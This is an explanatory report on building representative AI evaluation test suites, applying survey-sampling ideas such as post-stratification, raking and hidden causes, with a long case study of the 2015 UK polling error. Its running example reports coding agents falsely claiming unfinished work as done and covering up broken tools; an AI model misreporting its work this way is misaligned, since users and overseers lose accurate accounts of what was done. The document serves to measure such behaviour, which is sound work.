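# Building representative test suites when the causes of the target behavior are unknown

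## What does it mean for a test suite to be representative?

Evaluators measure how an AI system behaves by running it on a *test suite*, a set of prompts, conversations or tasks, and counting how often some *target behavior* occurs. Suppose they give 1,000 tasks to a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs programs on its own, and it reports unfinished work as finished in 15 of them, a rate of 1.5%. People mainly care how often the agent will do this on the tasks they give it next month. Evaluators have to infer that from the test suite, much as a pollster forecasts a national vote by questioning a couple of thousand people, so it matters which larger set of tasks the 1.5% is meant to describe.

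The behavior does occur. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." The agent had pushed to the wrong place, and the pull request the user had asked for never received the work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* analyzed 8,600 transcripts from real use and found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of sessions. That is close to the 1.5% above, but the similarity would show that laboratory and field results agree only if both figures were rates of the same thing over the same kind of situation.

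### One count, three rates

On the narrowest reading, 1.5% describes only these 1,000 tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), makes this reading explicit. It separates *benchmark accuracy*, performance on a fixed set of test items, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. The report covers correct answers, but the distinction applies directly to bad behavior too.

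The two rates differ in their uncertainty, and a little algebra shows why. A language model's output is partly random, so task $i$ has some probability $p_i$ that the agent misreports on any one run. If the evaluators run each of $n$ tasks $k$ times, the variance of the observed share has two parts:

$$\frac{E[p_i(1-p_i)]}{nk} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n}$$

More runs shrink the left-hand part, which comes from inconsistency on the same task. Shrinking the right-hand part requires more tasks, because it comes from differences between them. Someone can ignore the right-hand part only if they want the rate on this fixed suite rather than the rate over similar tasks.

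Two agents can each fail 15 of 1,000 tasks in very different ways. One fails the same 15 tasks every time and never fails the rest. Its failure rate on the suite is exactly 1.5%, but the 95% interval for its rate over similar tasks runs from about 0.9% to 2.5%, because another 1,000 tasks would contain a different number that it fails. The other agent has a 1.5% chance of failing each task. Rerunning the suite would give a different count, and running each task ten times would narrow the intervals for both its rate on the suite and its rate over similar tasks. A single run per task cannot distinguish these agents. Real models show both patterns. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the document, models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, but they were more consistent on each question and varied more between questions when solving word problems about small tables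 than when judging whether arguments were valid. According to the same summary, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

Generalized accuracy still refers to a population that the benchmark defines, because it covers only tasks similar to the benchmark's own. If the evaluators wrote 1,000 tidy tasks with clear instructions and working tools, the interval from 0.9% to 2.5% applies only to the rate over tasks of that kind. Most readers want a third rate, the one in the *target population*, which is all the situations the result is meant to hold for, usually those the system will meet in use. No standard error accounts for the difference between generalized accuracy and the rate in the target population.

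Evaluators also have to choose the target population, and the choice depends on their purpose. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of measuring text that demeans social groups. An evaluator who wants to learn what a typical user is likely to encounter should use outputs from typical use as the population, but outputs from adversarial use may be better for developing tools against abuse. Both populations are legitimate, so a percentage reported without naming the population could refer to either.

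### The vocabulary of polling

Survey statisticians have names for most of the ways a test suite can be unrepresentative, and their standard teaching example is the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll. The magazine mailed ballots to 10 million Americans, got 2.4 million back, and forecast that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won in a landslide. As Matthew Salganik explains in the textbook *Bit by Bit*, the magazine's target population was the voters of 1936, but its *sampling frame*, the list from which it took names, came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations. Owners of telephones and cars were richer than other voters and leaned toward Landon. Landon's supporters were also more likely to return their ballots (*nonresponse bias*), which made the error worse. The large number of ballots did not correct either problem.

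The correspondence with AI evaluation goes roughly like this:

| Opinion poll | Test suite |
|---|---|
| Voter | Conversation or task |
| Vote | Whether the target behavior occurs |
| Electorate | Target population |
| Telephone directory or voter roll | Sampling frame: usage logs, or a list of tasks |
| Quota of women over 60 | Quota of coding tasks in English |
| People who never answer | Situations nobody wrote a test for |
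| Election result | Rate in use after release, if anyone measures it |

Frames in AI evaluation have gaps too. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used real ChatGPT conversations, which are about as good a frame as anyone has. They acknowledge that their main experiments excluded users who do not share data for model improvement, temporary chats, enterprise customers, API use, the coding agent Codex, and every conversation with a file attached. A rate of false completion reports estimated from that frame would miss much of the work in which an agent has a task to complete.

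Given a frame, the cleanest procedure is a *probability sample*, in which every member has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, set out what this buys. If the population has $N$ members and member $j$ has selection probability $\pi_j$, the evaluator gives each sampled case a *weight* of $1/\pi_j$ and estimates the rate as

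$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \in S} \frac{y_j}{\pi_j}$$

where $S$ is the sample and $y_j$ is 1 if the behavior occurred and 0 if not. A conversation with a one-in-fifty chance of selection stands for fifty conversations. Over repeated samples the estimate is right on average, whatever causes the behavior. That last clause is the whole attraction, because nobody has to know the causes.

Conversations that reach a human reviewer because a user complained or a filter flagged them are not a random sample. To see how much this matters, Kawano and colleagues took a dataset in which users had graded every response and drew samples that included rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others. When they treated these samples as random, the error did not shrink as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

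When pollsters can't draw a probability sample, they divide the population into *strata*, also called cells, which are groups that share values of some recorded variables, such as women over 60 or, in a test suite, coding tasks in English. They may then set a *quota*, a fixed number of cases to collect in each stratum by whatever means. The cases collected may not represent their stratum, because an interviewer with a quota of 200 women tends to approach those who look willing to talk, and a test author with a quota of 200 long coding tasks writes the 200 that come to mind.

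Pollsters can also correct the proportions afterwards, by *post-stratification*. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 tasks were short and the agent misreported on 4 of them (0.5%), while 200 were long and it misreported on 11 (5.5%), but half of the tasks in real use are long. Short tasks make up 80% of the suite and 50% of the population, so each gets a weight of 50/80, or 0.625. Each long task gets a weight of 50/20, or 2.5. The weighted count is 4 × 0.625 + 11 × 2.5 = 30, which raises the estimate from 1.5% to 3.0%. The correction holds if the tested tasks within each stratum behave like the untested ones, an assumption this report calls *within-cell representativeness*.

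### Where the analogy is weak

An evaluator with full access to a company's logs can draw a real probability sample, because sampling logged conversations doesn't depend on anyone responding. Pollsters can hardly do this any more, since most of the people they contact don't answer. In AI evaluation, the gaps come from privacy settings, outsiders' lack of access to logs, and the limits of what test writers think of. Cases that test writers don't think of are more like voters missing from the telephone directory than voters who hang up, so the table's comparison with nonresponse is only approximate.

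A voter also casts only one vote, whereas an evaluator can run the same prompt a thousand times and estimate its $p_i$ closely. This is an advantage, but a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the next wording, let alone to a whole class of requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports an experiment with 25 rewrites of harmful queries, where rewording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

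Unlike pollsters, who can't make up respondents, test authors often invent their items, and often for good reasons. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from conferences between 2018 and 2024. At least some items were handcrafted in 43.3% of the benchmarks and generated by a language model in 31.2%, while only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined space of tasks. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) presents a suite of 200 tasks with deliberate faults, such as broken tools or a file that can't be downloaded, and reports that all 11 agents tested commonly covered up the failure. This finding is useful, but the tasks can't be weighted by their share of the population until someone finds out how often real tools break in comparable ways.

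Even items drawn from real sources are shaped by *selection*, the process, planned or not, that determines which situations enter a suite. Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics problems from an exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on those problems does not predict how well it handles large numbers.

Finally, the population changes over time. An electorate also changes somewhat between the poll and the vote, but releasing a new model can itself change the population, because people bring harder tasks to a more capable agent. Williams and colleagues list other causes of drift, including new applications, new tools, world events and the seasons, and they advise reading their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled.

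### How often, or whether at all

Even statisticians use "representative" to mean different things. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) cites a survey by William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller, who around 1980 found six uses of the word: an assertion made without argument, the absence of selective forces, a miniature of the population, a typical or ideal case, coverage of the population's variety, and a promise to specify the sampling method later.

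Two of these, the miniature and coverage, correspond to two different reasons for testing an AI system. To estimate *how often* a behavior occurs, an evaluator needs a miniature, with every kind of situation in proportion to its share of use, or weights that restore those proportions. Finding out *whether* the behavior occurs at all requires coverage, which means including some of every kind of situation, even the rare and strange ones, in proportions that need not match their shares of use. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard nickname this "Noah's Ark."

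A small random sample is a bad way to find rare failures. Williams and colleagues mention a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The probability that a random sample of 1 million would contain it is $1-(1-10^{-7})^{10^6}$, or a little under 10%. So people who look for rare failures skew the search toward them on purpose. Anthropic (2026) describes its simulations from that summer as showing what turns up when its researchers actively look for misalignment. *PosteriorBench* (2026) formalizes the task as taking a model's distribution over transcripts and a behavior the model rarely shows, then sampling efficiently from only the transcripts that show it. A perfect solution would return the behavior in 100% of its samples, whether the model shows it once in a hundred conversations or once in a billion.

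A reader can go wrong by using a number from one kind of suite to answer the question the other kind was built for. If evaluators found the 1,000 tasks by searching for failures, 15 hits are enough to show that the failure exists, but the 1.5% rate doesn't estimate how often it occurs in use unless the evaluators know how far they skewed the search and correct for it.

A suite can also be fit for one behavior and unfit for another. Fan (2013), in *Reconceptualizing Survey Representativeness for Evaluating and Using Nonprobability Samples*, argues that representativeness is a property of the measurement, not the sample. For example, a telephone survey may work well for questions about health but be useless for finding out why people don't use the telephone. In a pilot, Fan compared the internet users in one American survey with all its respondents. The two groups differed by more than five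 percentage points on whether they had a job, but not detectably in optimism. Similarly, a suite in which every tool works might give a good estimate of how often an agent swears but a bad one of how often it lies about having finished.

### Strata before causes

That last example is only a guess unless someone knows that broken tools cause false reports. A *hidden cause* is a variable that affects the target behavior but that the evaluators use in neither their quotas nor their weights. Suppose a tool broke in 20 of the 200 long tasks, with 8 false reports, while the other 180 ran smoothly, with 3. If tools break in 30% of long tasks in real use, the rate of false reports is about 13% for long tasks, not 5.5%, and about 6.8% overall. Evaluators who recorded only task length would report an overall rate of 3.0% and could not detect the error from their data.

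The obvious remedy is to stratify by the causes of the behavior, but nobody has established what they are. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) conjectures that training rewards the appearance of completion because the grader cannot always distinguish it from actual completion. That would suggest stratifying by how hard or tedious a task is and how easily someone can check the result. The paper also suggests that training tasks may have taken so little effort that models always did the work they claimed to have done, in which case similarity to the training tasks may matter more. It tests neither explanation. *Why do models task game* leaves open how much misreported work reflects deceptive intent and how much reflects only a habit of summarizing. Evaluators therefore mostly stratify by what the logs happen to record, such as language, topic and length.

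Pollsters face a similar problem, which led them to misjudge the 2015 British election even though they used quotas and weights. But they have studied elections for most of a century, can check their predictions against each result, and know, as *Bit by Bit* notes, that party identification predicts votes fairly well. Evaluators who want to count an agent's false completion reports have to choose their strata before anyone has found a feature of the tasks that predicts those reports as well as party identification predicts votes.

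## When does weighting remove bias, and when does it fail?

Evaluators can get the right rate by stratifying on whatever variables the logs record, even if those variables don't cause the behavior. Whether the rate is right depends on how the tested cases in each stratum compare with the untested ones.

Let $X$ be the recorded variables that the evaluators weight by, such as task type and language. Let $Y$ be 1 when the target behavior occurs and 0 when it doesn't, and let $S=1$ mark the cases in the test suite. Post-stratification takes the observed rate among the tested cases in each stratum $x$, written $\bar y_x$, and averages these rates using each stratum's share of the target population, $p(x)$:

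$$\hat\mu = \sum_x p(x)\,\bar y_x$$

The rate the evaluators want is $\mu = \sum_x p(x)\,P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$. The estimate equals it on average if

$$p(Y \mid X, S=1) = p(Y \mid X)$$

This equation expresses within-cell representativeness. Neither a quota nor a weight changes $\bar y_x$. If the long coding tasks in a suite are easier than those in real use, evaluators can match the proportion of long coding tasks exactly and still report the rate for the easier ones.

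The condition doesn't require the tasks in a stratum to resemble each other, because only the average matters. Zhang shows in *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* that a sample can omit some cases and still give the right answer if the omitted cases have the same average as the rest. But Zhang adds that only belief can justify extending the result to a case that has no chance of entering the sample.

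### What quotas assume

Random selection within each stratum satisfies the condition automatically. *On the Validity of Inferences from Non‐Random Samples* (Smith, 1983) examines when a statistician may ignore non-random selection, particularly with post-stratification and quotas. According to Zhang's summary, Smith requires a correct model of the outcome in the population and selection that doesn't change the modeled relationship in the sample. Smith thought the main argument for randomization in science was that it eliminates personal choice, and with it subjective selection bias. A test author who chooses 200 long coding tasks to fill a quota can introduce this bias with each choice.

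*A theory of quota surveys* (Deville, 1991) examines two ways to justify a quota sample without randomization. One is to model behavior, for example by assuming that everyone in a quota group has the same expected response, whoever the interviewer picks. The other is to model the sample, by treating the interviewers' choices as a random draw that happens to satisfy the quotas. For a test suite, the second approach assumes that test writers have no preference of any kind among the tasks that fit a quota, which is hard to believe of people who write tasks from imagination. Deville concluded that random sampling remained indispensable for large official surveys.

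*Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples* gives a more practical list of conditions under which quotas plus post-stratification can succeed:

- The quota variables capture what makes people take part in surveys.
- Inclusion within each group is roughly random, with no deliberate exclusions.
- Reliable outside figures exist for each group's share of the population.
- People who never answer surveys resemble those who do on the outcome in question.

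An evaluator with usage logs can usually meet the condition about population shares. The condition about people who never answer is harder to meet. In AI evaluation, the closest equivalent to these people is sessions that no evaluator may read, such as the enterprise traffic and temporary chats that Williams and colleagues excluded. Nobody can check whether a model misreports its work as often in those sessions as in the ones evaluators can read.

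### Matching totals without matching combinations

It is more plausible that a sample is representative within each cell when the cells are finer. *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* (2021) notes that this requires very fine cells and variables that predict both nonresponse and the outcome. But the number of cells grows quickly as variables are added. Six variables with five levels each make 15,625 cells, so a suite of 1,000 tasks would leave most of them empty.

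Pollsters avoid this problem by *raking*, which matches the population's totals one variable at a time. *balance* (2023), a paper on a Python package for weighting, describes adjusting the weights to match the population on gender, then adjusting those weights for age, then for education. The result comes close to the population's total for each variable, but combinations, such as young women with degrees, may still be in the wrong proportions.

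Raking therefore needs an assumption beyond within-cell representativeness. Either the combinations of variables are in the right proportions, or their proportions don't matter because the variables' effects on the behavior are additive. The example below has two variables, task type and length. In both the suite and real use, half of all tasks are coding tasks and half are long, so raking leaves every weight at 1.

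| Stratum | Share of use | Share of suite | Failure rate if effects add up | Failure rate if only the combination matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short writing | 40% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Long writing | 10% | 25% | 4% | 1% |
| Short coding | 10% | 25% | 4% | 1% |
| Long coding | 40% | 25% | 7% | 10% |
| **True rate in use** | | | **4.0%** | **4.6%** |
| **Raked estimate** | | | **4.0%** | **3.25%** |

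When coding and length each add three points, the raked estimate is exact. When only long coding tasks cause trouble, it is 1.35 points too low, even though every total matches. *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* (2021) describes the same limitation in regression terms: matching totals is equivalent to balancing a linear model with no interactions, and its authors say they seldom believe outcomes are linear.

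*Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (Hartman and Huang, 2022) cites a 2018 analysis of polls for the 2016 US presidential election, which showed that weighting by race, education and region separately was not enough. This is a reason to match the combinations of characteristics that might matter, as far as the data allow.

### The bias from a hidden cause

Now suppose the evaluators match every combination of their recorded variables, but a yes/no hidden cause $U$ also affects the behavior. Within stratum $x$, let $r_1(x)$ be the failure rate when $U$ is present and $r_0(x)$ the rate when it is absent. Let $u_S(x)$ be the share of tested cases that have $U$, and $u(x)$ the share in the population. Assume that tested and untested cases behave alike once they match on both $X$ and $U$. Then the expected failure rate among tested cases in the stratum is

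$$r_0(x) + u_S(x)\,[r_1(x)-r_0(x)]$$

and the rate in the population has the same form, with $u(x)$ in place of $u_S(x)$. Subtracting one from the other, and weighting each stratum by its population share, gives the bias that remains after post-stratification:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_x p(x)\,\big[u_S(x)-u(x)\big]\,\big[r_1(x)-r_0(x)\big]$$

Each term contains a product, so a hidden cause adds error in a stratum only if it both changes the failure rate there and is more or less common in the tests than in use. Errors in different strata can cancel, but evaluators who don't know $U$ have no reason to expect that.

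The formula reproduces the gap between the reported failure rate of 3.0% and the true rate of 6.8% in the earlier example of broken tools and long tasks. Tools broke in 10% of the long tasks tested and 30% of those in real use, and the failure rate was 40% with a broken tool and 1.7% without. Long tasks made up half of real use, so the bias is 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.30) × (0.40 − 0.017), or −3.8 points.

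The same formula applies when the weights leave out a combination of variables. In the raking example, long coding tasks make up 25% of the suite and 40% of use, and the combination adds nine points to the failure rate. Multiplying the difference in shares, −0.15, by 9 gives the 1.35-point shortfall. Hartman and Huang make the general point that the omitted variable $U$ can be a variable nobody recorded or an interaction between recorded variables that the weights leave out.

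### Which variables are worth weighting by?

A recorded variable must also be linked to both selection and behavior for weighting by it to remove much bias. In *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, Little and Vartivarian (2005) worked out how weighting affects bias and variance when one or both links are weak. They then simulated surveys with ten weighting cells and a true mean of about 26.4. The last column below gives the typical error (root mean squared error) without and with weights, for samples of 400 people, of whom about 52% responded.

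| Link to response | Link to outcome | Effect on bias | Effect on variance | Typical error, unweighted → weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | Little | Little | 1.04 → 1.05 |
| Strong | Weak | Little | Increases | 1.07 → 1.66 |
| Weak | Strong | Little | Decreases | 1.15 → 0.82 |
| Strong | Strong | Decreases | Decreases | 7.02 → 1.06 |

(Where the table gives "strong", these error figures come from the simulations with the strongest link.)

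As the table shows, weighting can lower variance as well as bias. Suppose half of real use is coding, but a random sample happens to contain 54% coding. If coding tasks fail more often than other tasks, the raw failure rate will be too high, and weighting coding back to 50% corrects that error. This works because task type is linked to failure, even if selection has nothing to do with task type. Without that link, uneven weights make some results count more than others, which adds noise to the estimate with no benefit.

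Little and Vartivarian conclude that a weighting variable should above all predict the outcome, and that predicting who responds is useful but secondary. When a test suite uses one set of weights to measure several behaviors, weights that correct the estimated rate of false completion reports may only add noise to the estimated rate of swearing.

Little and Vartivarian also tried using, for each outcome, whichever of the weighted and unweighted means had the lower estimated error. This worked well when weighting removed a large bias. When weighting only added noise, this method often led to the wrong choice, and its typical error was 1.41, compared with 1.07 for the unweighted mean and 1.66 for the weighted mean.

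In all these simulations, respondents and nonrespondents in the same cell had the same distribution of outcomes. Little and Vartivarian warn that without this condition, weighting can move an estimate further from the truth.

### An example in which weighting makes the estimate worse

Suppose real use of an agent is half coding and half writing, while a test suite is 80% coding. The agent falsely reports success in 1% of sessions where its tools work and in 30% of sessions with an earlier tool error. Within each type of task, tool errors are a tenth as common in the tests as in real use, perhaps because the test writers made sure everything ran.

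| | Coding | Writing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 50% | 50% | |
| Share of suite | 80% | 20% | |
| Tool errors in use | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| Tool errors in suite | 2% | 0.4% | 1.68% |
| False reports in use | 6.80% | 2.16% | 4.48% |
| False reports in suite | 1.58% | 1.12% | 1.49% |

The true rate is 4.48%, and the raw suite gives 1.49%. The evaluators notice that the suite has too many coding tasks, so they weight the results by task type. This correction is legitimate, but it lowers the estimate to (1.58% + 1.12%)/2 = 1.35%, which is further from the true rate.

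Weighting by task type made the estimate less accurate because the suite has two faults that push in opposite directions. Too much coding raises the estimate slightly, and too few tool errors lower it a lot. The weights correct only the excess coding, which had been partly offsetting the shortage of tool errors. If tool errors had been as common in the tests as in use, the suite with too much coding would have given 5.87%, and the same weights would have corrected it to exactly 4.48%.

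The bias formula accounts for the whole of the remaining error:

$$0.5\,(0.02-0.20)(0.29) + 0.5\,(0.004-0.04)(0.29) = -0.0313$$

Weighting by tool errors instead gives 12% × 30% + 88% × 1%, which is 4.48%. The evaluators don't also need to weight by task type, because in this example it makes no difference to the rate of false reports once they account for whether a tool failed.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, though. In a suite of 1,000 sessions, only about 17 contain a tool error, and those 17 must represent 12% of all use. The standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, roughly what a random sample of 230 real sessions would give, so the *effective sample size* is about 230. With weights for task type alone, the standard error is only about 0.4 points, but the 95% interval, roughly 0.5% to 2.2%, excludes the true rate. Adding more tests of the same kind would narrow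 the interval without removing the bias.

The test results would also mislead evaluators who tried to follow Little and Vartivarian's advice. In the suite, task type barely predicts false reports (1.58% against 1.12%), but in real use the rate is more than three times as high in coding sessions as in writing sessions. The suite has too few tool errors to show most of that difference. Evaluators who choose strata by looking for what predicts failure in the suite will find only causes that are common enough there to detect.

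Hartman and Huang still expect weighting to reduce bias in most cases where the weighting variables correlate with the outcome. When they reweighted a Michigan poll from October 2020, the estimated Democratic lead fell from 7.3 points to 4.6, closer to the actual result of 2.8. But a change in the estimate after weighting is not evidence that it moved in the right direction.

### Proxies

Evaluators may be able to correct for an unrecorded cause if they have a *proxy*, a recorded variable that stands in for it. Hartman and Huang give the example of interest in politics, which affects both who answers polls and how they vote. Pollsters have no population figures for it, but they do have figures for age and education. If these account for most of the variation in political interest, weighting by them removes most of the bias, and only the unexplained variation can still cause any. *Sensitivity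 Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (2022) applies the same reasoning to participants' motivation, for which education and past earnings might be proxies.

For tool errors, a natural proxy is whether the agent repeated a command. Suppose the agent repeats a command in 90% of sessions with a tool error and 5% of sessions without one, both in tests and in use. Even with a proxy this accurate, weighting the suite by repeated commands raises the estimate only to 2.1%, less than half of the true 4.48%.

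Tool errors are too rare in the tests for this weighting to work well. About 71% of real sessions with a repeated command contain a tool error, but only 24% of such test sessions do, so giving those test sessions more weight mostly adds harmless cases. If the proxy still missed a tenth of the tool errors but never flagged a session without one, the estimate would be 4.2%. When the suite under-represents a cause, a proxy that rarely gives false alarms can be much more useful than one that catches nearly every case. For example, a log entry that appears only when a tool returns an error code would be better than a general sign of difficulty, such as session length.

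### When no recorded variable suffices

Statisticians often treat the cases outside a sample as missing data. Sugden and Smith (1984) trace the idea to Donald Rubin's 1976 work, which Smith then extended to designs such as quota sampling. Outcomes are *missing at random* if selection doesn't depend on them once we account for the recorded variables, and *missing not at random* if it still does.

In slides on combining probability and nonprobability samples, Elliott splits the problem into a model of the outcome $Y$ given $X$ and a model of selection given $Y$ and $X$. In a probability sample, selection depends only on $X$, so $Y$ drops out of the selection model. In other samples, selection may also depend on $Y$.

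Whether data are missing at random depends on which variables evaluators have recorded. In the tool-error example, sessions with false reports tend to have tool errors, and the suite contains few sessions with tool errors. Selection therefore depends on the outcome if evaluators know only the task type. Recording tool errors in both the tests and real use removes this dependence. Evaluators outside the company could count the tool errors in every test transcript, but without usage logs they wouldn't know that the rate in real use, which they need to weight toward, is 12%. Hartman and Huang call a variable measured in the sample but not in the population a *partially observed* confounder. Evaluators can assume a range of values for it and use bounds and sensitivity analysis to work out what they can conclude.

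Selection can also depend on the behavior directly. If a suite matches real use perfectly, including tool errors, but its developers discard half of the runs with a false report because they blame the test software, the observed rate drops from 4.48% to 2.3%. If they discard such runs equally often for every kind of task, weights based on task features can't correct the loss, because no task feature explains it. Selection can also raise the observed rate. If a review queue is twice as likely to include a conversation with a false report as one without, the rate in the queue will be 8.6%.

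### Why the suite cannot confirm its own weights

The suite's own results can't show whether within-cell representativeness holds, because the outcomes of the untested cases are missing. Zhang considers an indirect check, which takes a variable that the weights don't use but whose population total is known, and tests whether the weighted sample reproduces that total. For example, evaluators might check whether the weighted suite has the right share of sessions in English. A match is reassuring only if the variable correlates with the behavior, so a match on language would reveal little about tool errors. But if the variable does correlate, the evaluators should have included it in the weights from the start, and then it could no longer serve as a check. Zhang calls this a dilemma because building the best estimate reduces the ability to verify it.

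Zhang proposes observing the outcome in a separate probability sample. In the tool-error example, evaluators could draw 500 real sessions at random and check each for a false report. They would expect a rate near 4.5%, with a 95% interval from about 2.7% to 6.3%. That would be enough to reject the suite's estimate of 1.35%, even if nobody had yet thought of tool errors.

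## Why did the polls miss the 2015 UK election?

Pollsters can eventually check their weighted samples against an election, which counts every vote. On 7 May 2015 British pollsters learned that their samples had given the wrong result. Their final polls had, on average, put the Conservatives and Labour at 34% each, but the Conservatives won 37.8% of the vote in Great Britain and Labour won 31.2%. The Conservatives also won a majority of seats, when most people had expected that no party would.

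Chance alone can't explain the miss. In a simple random sample of 1,000 voters, the margin of error on the gap between two parties with a third of the vote each is about five points either way, so one small poll might miss by 6.6 points by chance. But *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls* (Sturgis, Baker and colleagues, 2016) lists twelve final polls, and eleven of them fell between a one-point Conservative lead and a two-point Labour lead. YouGov interviewed 10,307 people, enough to bring the margin below two points, and still had the parties tied. Only SurveyMonkey, which recruited people as they finished unrelated online questionnaires, had the Conservatives six points ahead, and its figures for both parties were too low. The polls did well on the smaller parties, with average errors of 1.4 points or less.

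All these companies filled quotas by telephone or from online panels, then weighted the respondents to match the population on variables such as age, sex, region and social grade. Nearly all then multiplied each person's weight by an estimated probability of voting. This method gives the right answer if the sample is representative within each weighting cell, the turnout probabilities are accurate, and people vote the way they said they would.

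### What the inquiry ruled out

The day after the election, the British Polling Council and the Market Research Society announced an independent inquiry, chaired by Patrick Sturgis. The nine companies that belonged to the Council handed over the individual responses from their first, penultimate and final campaign polls. Sturgis and colleagues recalculated every published estimate from these data and matched them all to within rounding. They also checked the companies' demographic targets against official statistics and found them correct, unlike the targets used in 1992, when the polls had failed in a similar way. The pollsters had therefore weighted their samples as they intended.

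The inquiry then examined eight possible causes: the treatment of postal voters, overseas voters, unregistered voters, question wording, late changes of mind, deliberate misreporting, turnout weights and unrepresentative samples. Some were easy to dismiss. Overseas voters, for example, made up 0.2% of the electorate, so even if all of them had voted Conservative, it would have made no visible difference.

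*Late swing* would mean that the polls were right when the interviews took place and voters moved afterwards. Several companies interviewed the same people again after the election, and five of these surveys were usable. Among people who said they had voted, the Conservative lead was on average 1.8 points higher after the election than before it, or 0.6 points higher when larger surveys are given more weight. In YouGov's own post-mortem, *Polling Error in the 2015 UK General Election*, Rivers and Wells report a similar result from 27,315 people interviewed both before and after the election. About six in seven had voted as they said they would. On average, 0.5% had moved from Labour to the Conservatives and 0.4% had moved the other way.

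One company, Survation, argued for late swing. Its telephone poll on the eve of the election, published only afterwards, showed the Conservatives six points ahead. Sturgis and colleagues point out that all the interviews took place within six hours, so the result may reflect who happened to be at home.

The evidence suggests that "shy Tories", Conservative voters too embarrassed to tell pollsters the truth, had at most a small effect, although they were the popular explanation for the miss. If they had lied before the election and been honest afterwards, the second interviews would have revealed it, just as they would have revealed a late swing. People who lied both times are harder to rule out. But two academic surveys soon after the election slightly overstated the Conservative share, even though the interviews were face to face, where embarrassment should matter more than on an online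 form. Rivers and Wells leave open a small effect because even the exit poll understated the Conservative share by 1.4 points, but they call this argument speculative.

Poor turnout weights explain little of the miss. Most companies asked people how likely they were to vote and converted the answers into probabilities by rule of thumb. YouGov's probabilities implied a turnout of 89.7%, but actual turnout was 66.1%. Sturgis and colleagues tested how much this mattered by keeping only the respondents who later said they had voted, as if the pollsters had known in advance who would turn out. The new estimates ranged from a 2.1-point Labour lead to a 0.5-point Conservative lead, hardly better than the originals.

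Labour supporters were also not unusually likely to stay home after saying they would vote. YouGov staff looked up 5,284 panel members in local electoral registers. The registers confirmed that 88.0% of those who said they had voted Conservative had voted, compared with 89.4% of those who said they had voted Labour. The British Election Study, one of the two academic surveys, did find more false claims of voting among Labour supporters (12%) than among Conservatives (8%). Removing these people would have raised the Conservative lead by 1.6 points, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

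### Right proportions, wrong people

The inquiry blamed the polls' samples because it had ruled out the other explanations and could compare the polls directly with two academic surveys. The British Election Study (BES) and the British Social Attitudes survey (BSA) both started from a random sample of addresses, chose one adult at random from each, and allowed no substitutes. Interviewers went back repeatedly until they got an answer or a refusal. The BES had a response rate of 56% and showed a Conservative lead of 7 points, while the BSA had a response rate of 51% and showed a lead of 6 points.

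The BES overstated the Conservative share, the BSA overstated Labour's, and both understated support for the UK Independence Party. Both surveys also took place after the election, when some people may have falsely claimed to have backed the winner. But the pollsters' second interviews also took place after the election and did not come close to the true lead, so the sampling method is a much better explanation than the timing.

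The polls misjudged how people voted within groups, even when the groups were the right size. In the polls that asked about postal voting, 21% of the weighted sample had voted by post, almost exactly the true 20.9%. These postal voters split evenly between the Conservatives and Labour, at 35% each, whereas postal voters in the British Election Study favored the Conservatives by 45% to 29%. Checking the proportion of postal voters would have been falsely reassuring, because it would not have detected this error.

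The same thing happened with region and age. The polls understated the Conservatives most in regions where the party was strongest. Rivers and Wells give the figures by age for people who said they had voted:

| Age | Conservative lead, BES | Conservative lead, YouGov | Share of BES voters | Share of YouGov voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | −16.1 | −12.1 | 9.1% | 10.7% |
| 25–34 | −18.6 | −5.8 | 13.3% | 13.6% |
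| 35–44 | −9.1 | −6.6 | 14.3% | 16.1% |
| 45–54 | +16.6 | −5.6 | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| 55–64 | +17.1 | +2.0 | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| 65–74 | +25.6 | +17.1 | 15.1% | 17.3% |
| 75 and over | +27.8 | +25.1 | 12.2% | 3.6% |
| **All voters** | **+8.1** | **+0.2** | | |

If YouGov had interviewed voters in the BES's age proportions but found the same leads within each age group, its overall Conservative lead would have risen from 0.2 points to 2.0. The other six points of the gap come from differences within the age groups, especially among people aged 45 to 64. YouGov overstated the Conservative lead among people under 45, which offset part of the error in the older groups. The BES figure for any one age group is uncertain by roughly ten points, so the individual rows are less reliable than the overall pattern.

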